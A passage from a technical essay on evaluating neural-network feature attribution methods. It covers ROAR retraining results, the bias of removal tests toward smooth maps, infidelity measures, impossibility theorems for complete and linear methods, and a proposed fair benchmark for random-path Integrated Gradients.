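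One visit is also too few to measure the region's effect. With 299 paths, about three enter it, so the estimate has a relative error of about 58% even if the credit is the same on each of them. Reducing that error to 10% takes roughly 9,900 paths. A path can also cross a narrow region between two steps, without sampling a gradient inside it.

More samples do not help if the sampling scheme practically never produces the inputs that matter. With SmoothGrad's noise at 15% of the pixel range, darkening a patch of 1,000 pixels by an average of 10% of that range would be an event of about 21 standard deviations, so no feasible number of noisy copies will include such a patch.

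### The ROAR study

Hooker and colleagues used ROAR, which removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the model, to test 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image datasets. They used 25 steps for IG and 15 copies for SmoothGrad, and trained five ResNet-50 networks on each altered dataset.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from showing the network unfamiliar images.

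The table gives accuracy, in percent, after removing the top-ranked 90% of pixels and retraining. Lower accuracy is better. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of food.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| IG | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
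| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 64.5 | 82.9 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad applied to IG | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |

IG does worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad does worse than IG. On Birdsnap, a new network trained on only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest came within two points of the accuracy reached with all pixels. The pattern on ImageNet is similar, with accuracy of 68.2% for IG and 11.1% for squared SmoothGrad.

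Part of the explanation is that these rankings put strongly negative values last, so the pixels left in the image include some that matter a great deal. Squaring a single gradient or IG map before ranking fixes this, but Hooker and colleagues found that it made the maps only slightly better than random.

Squared SmoothGrad squares each noisy gradient before averaging, so positive and negative slopes cannot cancel. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, which is why VarGrad gives such similar results. Taken at face value, the study suggests that the variation between samples is much more useful than their average.

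### Why a better ROAR score can mislead

Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. This difference may explain much of the two methods' success. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels that ignore the model. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, networks retrained on images missing a random 90% of their pixels reached 62.0% accuracy, but only 5.3% when the missing pixels formed one random rectangle of the same total area. Neighboring pixels carry similar information, so scattered gaps are easy to fill in.

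Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps without using the model or the image. Such blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases, gave almost the same results.

Among the unprocessed maps, a linear fit on smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Blurring did not consistently help Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

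Their proof that ROAR can favor a worse explanation uses two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a correct label that always equals $x_1$. Suppose half of the models being explained rely on $x_1$ and half on $x_2$. An accurate map highlights whichever feature the model uses. A map that always highlights $x_1$ gives no information about the model, but it gets the better ROAR score because removing $x_1$ removes all the information about the label from the data.

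Other experiments support this. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing the maps from its own method made that method perform on par with the best ones. When pixels were removed according to IG's ranking, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that IG did poorly on CIFAR-10, even though it satisfies completeness and Sensitivity.

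The ROAR comparison between stick-breaking paths and IG therefore needs IG's own map, blurred to the same smoothness, as a control. Without it, we can't tell how much of stick-breaking's lead over IG comes from the random paths.

### What insertion and deletion scores measure

A deletion test must replace the removed feature with some other value, and the choice of value can decide which method wins. For the gloves at $(1, 3)$, the test gives the best score to the ranking whose first removal lowers the output most.

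| Fill-in values for $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output after replacing $x_1$ | Output after replacing $x_2$ | Preferred first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| $(0, 2)$ | 0 | 1 | $x_1$ |
| $(2, 2)$ | 2 | 1 | $x_2$ |

When removed features are replaced with zeros, neither deletion nor insertion can distinguish IG's attribution, $(1, 0)$, from $(0, 1)$. Insertion fails because restoring one kind of glove leaves the output at 0. With the other two replacement choices, the tests give better scores to opposite rankings of the features, even though the function and input are the same.

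Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, give a general version of this point. They score an explanation $\varphi$, a list of slopes, by how well it predicts the effect of random changes $I$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I\cdot\varphi - (F(x) - F(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

A lower score is better, and the best explanation depends on how the features are changed. The gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature, zeroing each feature in turn is best when the changes do the same, and Shapley values are best for a suitable distribution over subsets of features. If $I$ is always the difference from one reference point, every complete method gets a perfect score once we divide each feature's credit by that feature's change, so we cannot use the score to choose between paths.

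Yeh and colleagues' second measure is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves slightly. An explanation that never changes scores perfectly on it, whatever the model does. They found that moderate smoothing usually improves both measures.

Insertion and deletion tests tend to give smooth maps better scores for the same reason that a random rectangle did so well in ROAR. Yeh and colleagues likewise argue that removing random pixels loses little information while their neighbors remain, so they remove square patches instead.

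The benchmark in *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes a removal test in which SmoothGrad and IG each use 50 gradients. SmoothGrad scores 5.19, IG 5.82 and the plain single gradient 5.91, where lower is better. The uncertainty ranges for IG and the plain gradient overlap, so IG's 49 extra gradients improved its score very little, if at all. Some of SmoothGrad's lead could come from the test favoring smooth maps.

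### Tests with a known answer

Tests in which the important features are known in advance avoid these problems. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR this way, using generated data in which only four of 16 features carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 had been removed, but without retraining it fell early, as if the ranking were good.

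Two more recent tests from earlier sections also had known answers. The 2026 genetics study planted them in the data, and the 2025 benchmark of language-model circuits planted one in a model. Neither planted a dependence that can't be detected along IG's straight segment, so neither shows whether random paths can recover one.

Researchers can also measure the answer on a real network by running it on many altered inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 inputs per network, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They then tested whether the attributions could predict which direction raises the output, and whether the model responds to the feature at all.

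IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. On the five tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, no method did much better than chance. The questions suit local methods because they concern small changes near the input, but people do use attributions to answer them, for example to decide what a loan applicant should change.

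### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that no complete and linear method can guarantee better answers than guessing. Suppose a user wants to distinguish two possible behaviors of the model as feature $j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its value $x_j$, such as rising or falling. The user sees only the attributions. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behavior, that the user answers correctly. Sensitivity is the same for the second behavior. The theorem states that

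$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip also achieves a sum of 1. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The method is complete: the credits sum to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the reference distribution. A single reference point is a special case.
2. The method is linear in a narrow sense: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.
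3. Feature $j$ can take every value in some open interval that contains the whole neighborhood, and the reference distribution gives positive probability to values inside the interval but outside the neighborhood.
4. For both behaviors, the set of possible models includes every function that behaves that way throughout the neighborhood, whatever the other features are, and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

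The fourth condition holds for ReLU networks of reasonable size if the two behaviors are piecewise linear. The third condition fails for a black pixel when the reference image is also black, but IG gives that pixel zero attribution anyway.

A one-dimensional example shows the idea behind the proof. Take 0 as the reference point, 1 as the input and $\delta = 0.1$. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 1 - \delta = 0.9$, then falls with slope −1. Both models output 0 at the reference point and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the feature a credit of 1 in both. Yet raising the feature above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

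IG has both of the properties the theorem requires, and the theorem limits what a user can learn from any method that has them. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as a proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

Failures also occur in less carefully chosen models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and $n$ is at least 2. They show that at $x = 1$, the credit and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. Their calculation assumes that the reference values average zero, but their stated result omits this condition. With a single reference value of 0.9 and $n = 2$, the signs would differ only about 1% of the time.

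### Why random paths do not escape it

Let $A_i^\gamma$ be the credit of feature $i$ along a path $\gamma$ from $x'$ to $x$. If we draw the path at random, completeness survives the averaging:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[A_i^\gamma\big] = \mathbb{E}_\gamma\Big[\sum_i A_i^\gamma\Big] = F(x) - F(x')$$

For a model of the form $F(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, the slope in feature $i$ depends only on that feature, so

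$$A_i^\gamma = \int_0^1 f_i'(\gamma_i(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the path, so averaging over paths gives the same value. Stick-breaking paths and Shapley-Shubik are therefore complete and linear in the theorem's sense. So is Guided IG, even though it is not linear in the usual, stronger sense. Averaging over reference points also preserves both properties, so Expected Gradients has them too.

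The models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions, so each feature gets the same credit on every path. The spread across random paths is therefore zero and doesn't help either. Random paths recover interactions between features, like the one between left and right gloves, but the theorem relies on the fact that a single feature's effect can change direction between the reference point and the input.

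In the one-dimensional example, IG computes the missing information but discards it by summing the gradients. The last gradient, taken at the input, is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second, so a user who also looked at that gradient could answer the question.

SmoothGrad is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, but that does not guarantee that it works. Bilodeau and colleagues state a guarantee for the plain gradient in a sufficiently small neighborhood, but in their proof the size of that neighborhood depends on the model. For any size fixed in advance, a function can be flat at the input and start to climb steeply halfway to the edge of the neighborhood. Its gradient at the input is then the same as a constant function's.

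Their alternative is to query the model directly at many nearby inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations can detect whether changing ten pixels by 5% has an effect of more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. The chance of missing an effect shrinks with each query, as it does for random paths, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

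Two other impossibility results depend on correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that crediting features individually fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that crediting groups can succeed. In the glove example, a group containing both kinds would get the whole unit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rely on different features.

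### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. They start with a set of possible models and keep those that make the observed prediction, then narrow these to the models that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second set has lower Rademacher complexity than the first. Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of how well a set of models can fit random labels.

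Gradients are not informative for the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. We can change any such function in a tiny area around the input to give it any gradient we choose, without affecting its values at other data points. Gradients become informative if both their size and their rate of change have known limits. A known limit on size alone is not enough unless the explanation comes with a guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within some radius.

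Covering more of the input space does not solve the problem by itself. SHAP averages the model's output over the whole data distribution but is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. It is informative for trees of limited depth once there are enough data points.

Günther and colleagues do not analyze IG, and suggest that it might behave differently because its paths cover larger regions. But with two or more features, their construction still works for the set of all differentiable functions. We can take any function that makes the right prediction and replace it with the real model inside a thin tube around IG's segment, blending the two smoothly at the edge. The new function has the same IG credits as the real model but can behave in any way outside the tube. Randomly drawn data points almost never lie exactly on the segment, so a thin enough tube misses them all. The argument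 also works for thirty random paths, which only add thirty more thin tubes. Infinitely many paths could fill the space between the endpoints, so the argument does not settle the case of an exact average over them.

This means that a user needs some assurance about how quickly the model can change between the points a method visits. SmoothGrad users have that assurance for the blurred model, but not for the original. Some heatmaps may still be useful without it, because trained networks are far less varied than differentiable functions in general.

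### A fair test

The choice of method matters because the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A fair comparison would first give every method the same number of gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) does this for components of language models, giving each method 2,000 backward passes. It scores each method by how much of the model's performance the selected components preserve. IG and Expected Gradients scored nearly the same, with each ahead on four of the ten tasks and the other two tied. Random reference points therefore brought no clear gain for the same number of gradients. The paper's own method, which learns which components to keep, scored highest on every task.

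The test would also need models with a dependence that IG is known to miss. One could train image networks to compute $h_k$, the function that hides a steep region from IG, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the average brightness of two large areas. The training data should include images with $x_1 > x_2$, so that the hidden behavior is learned rather than accidental. Half of the networks would have $k = 0$ and ignore the second area, and the other half would have a range of larger $k$ values. The score would measure how reliably a method's credit for the second area separates the two groups.

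With a budget of 900 gradients, IG could use 900 steps, SmoothGrad 900 noisy copies, and Expected Gradients 900 draws. Stick-breaking paths, or SmoothGrad applied to IG, could use 30 runs of 30 steps each. Randomized Path-Integration would have to average its maps or choose one using a measure that isn't part of the final score. Researchers would tune noise levels and other settings on separate networks.

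If the calculations in earlier sections are right, random paths that brighten whole areas at different times should detect the dependence, while noise or schedules that are independent from pixel to pixel should mostly miss it.
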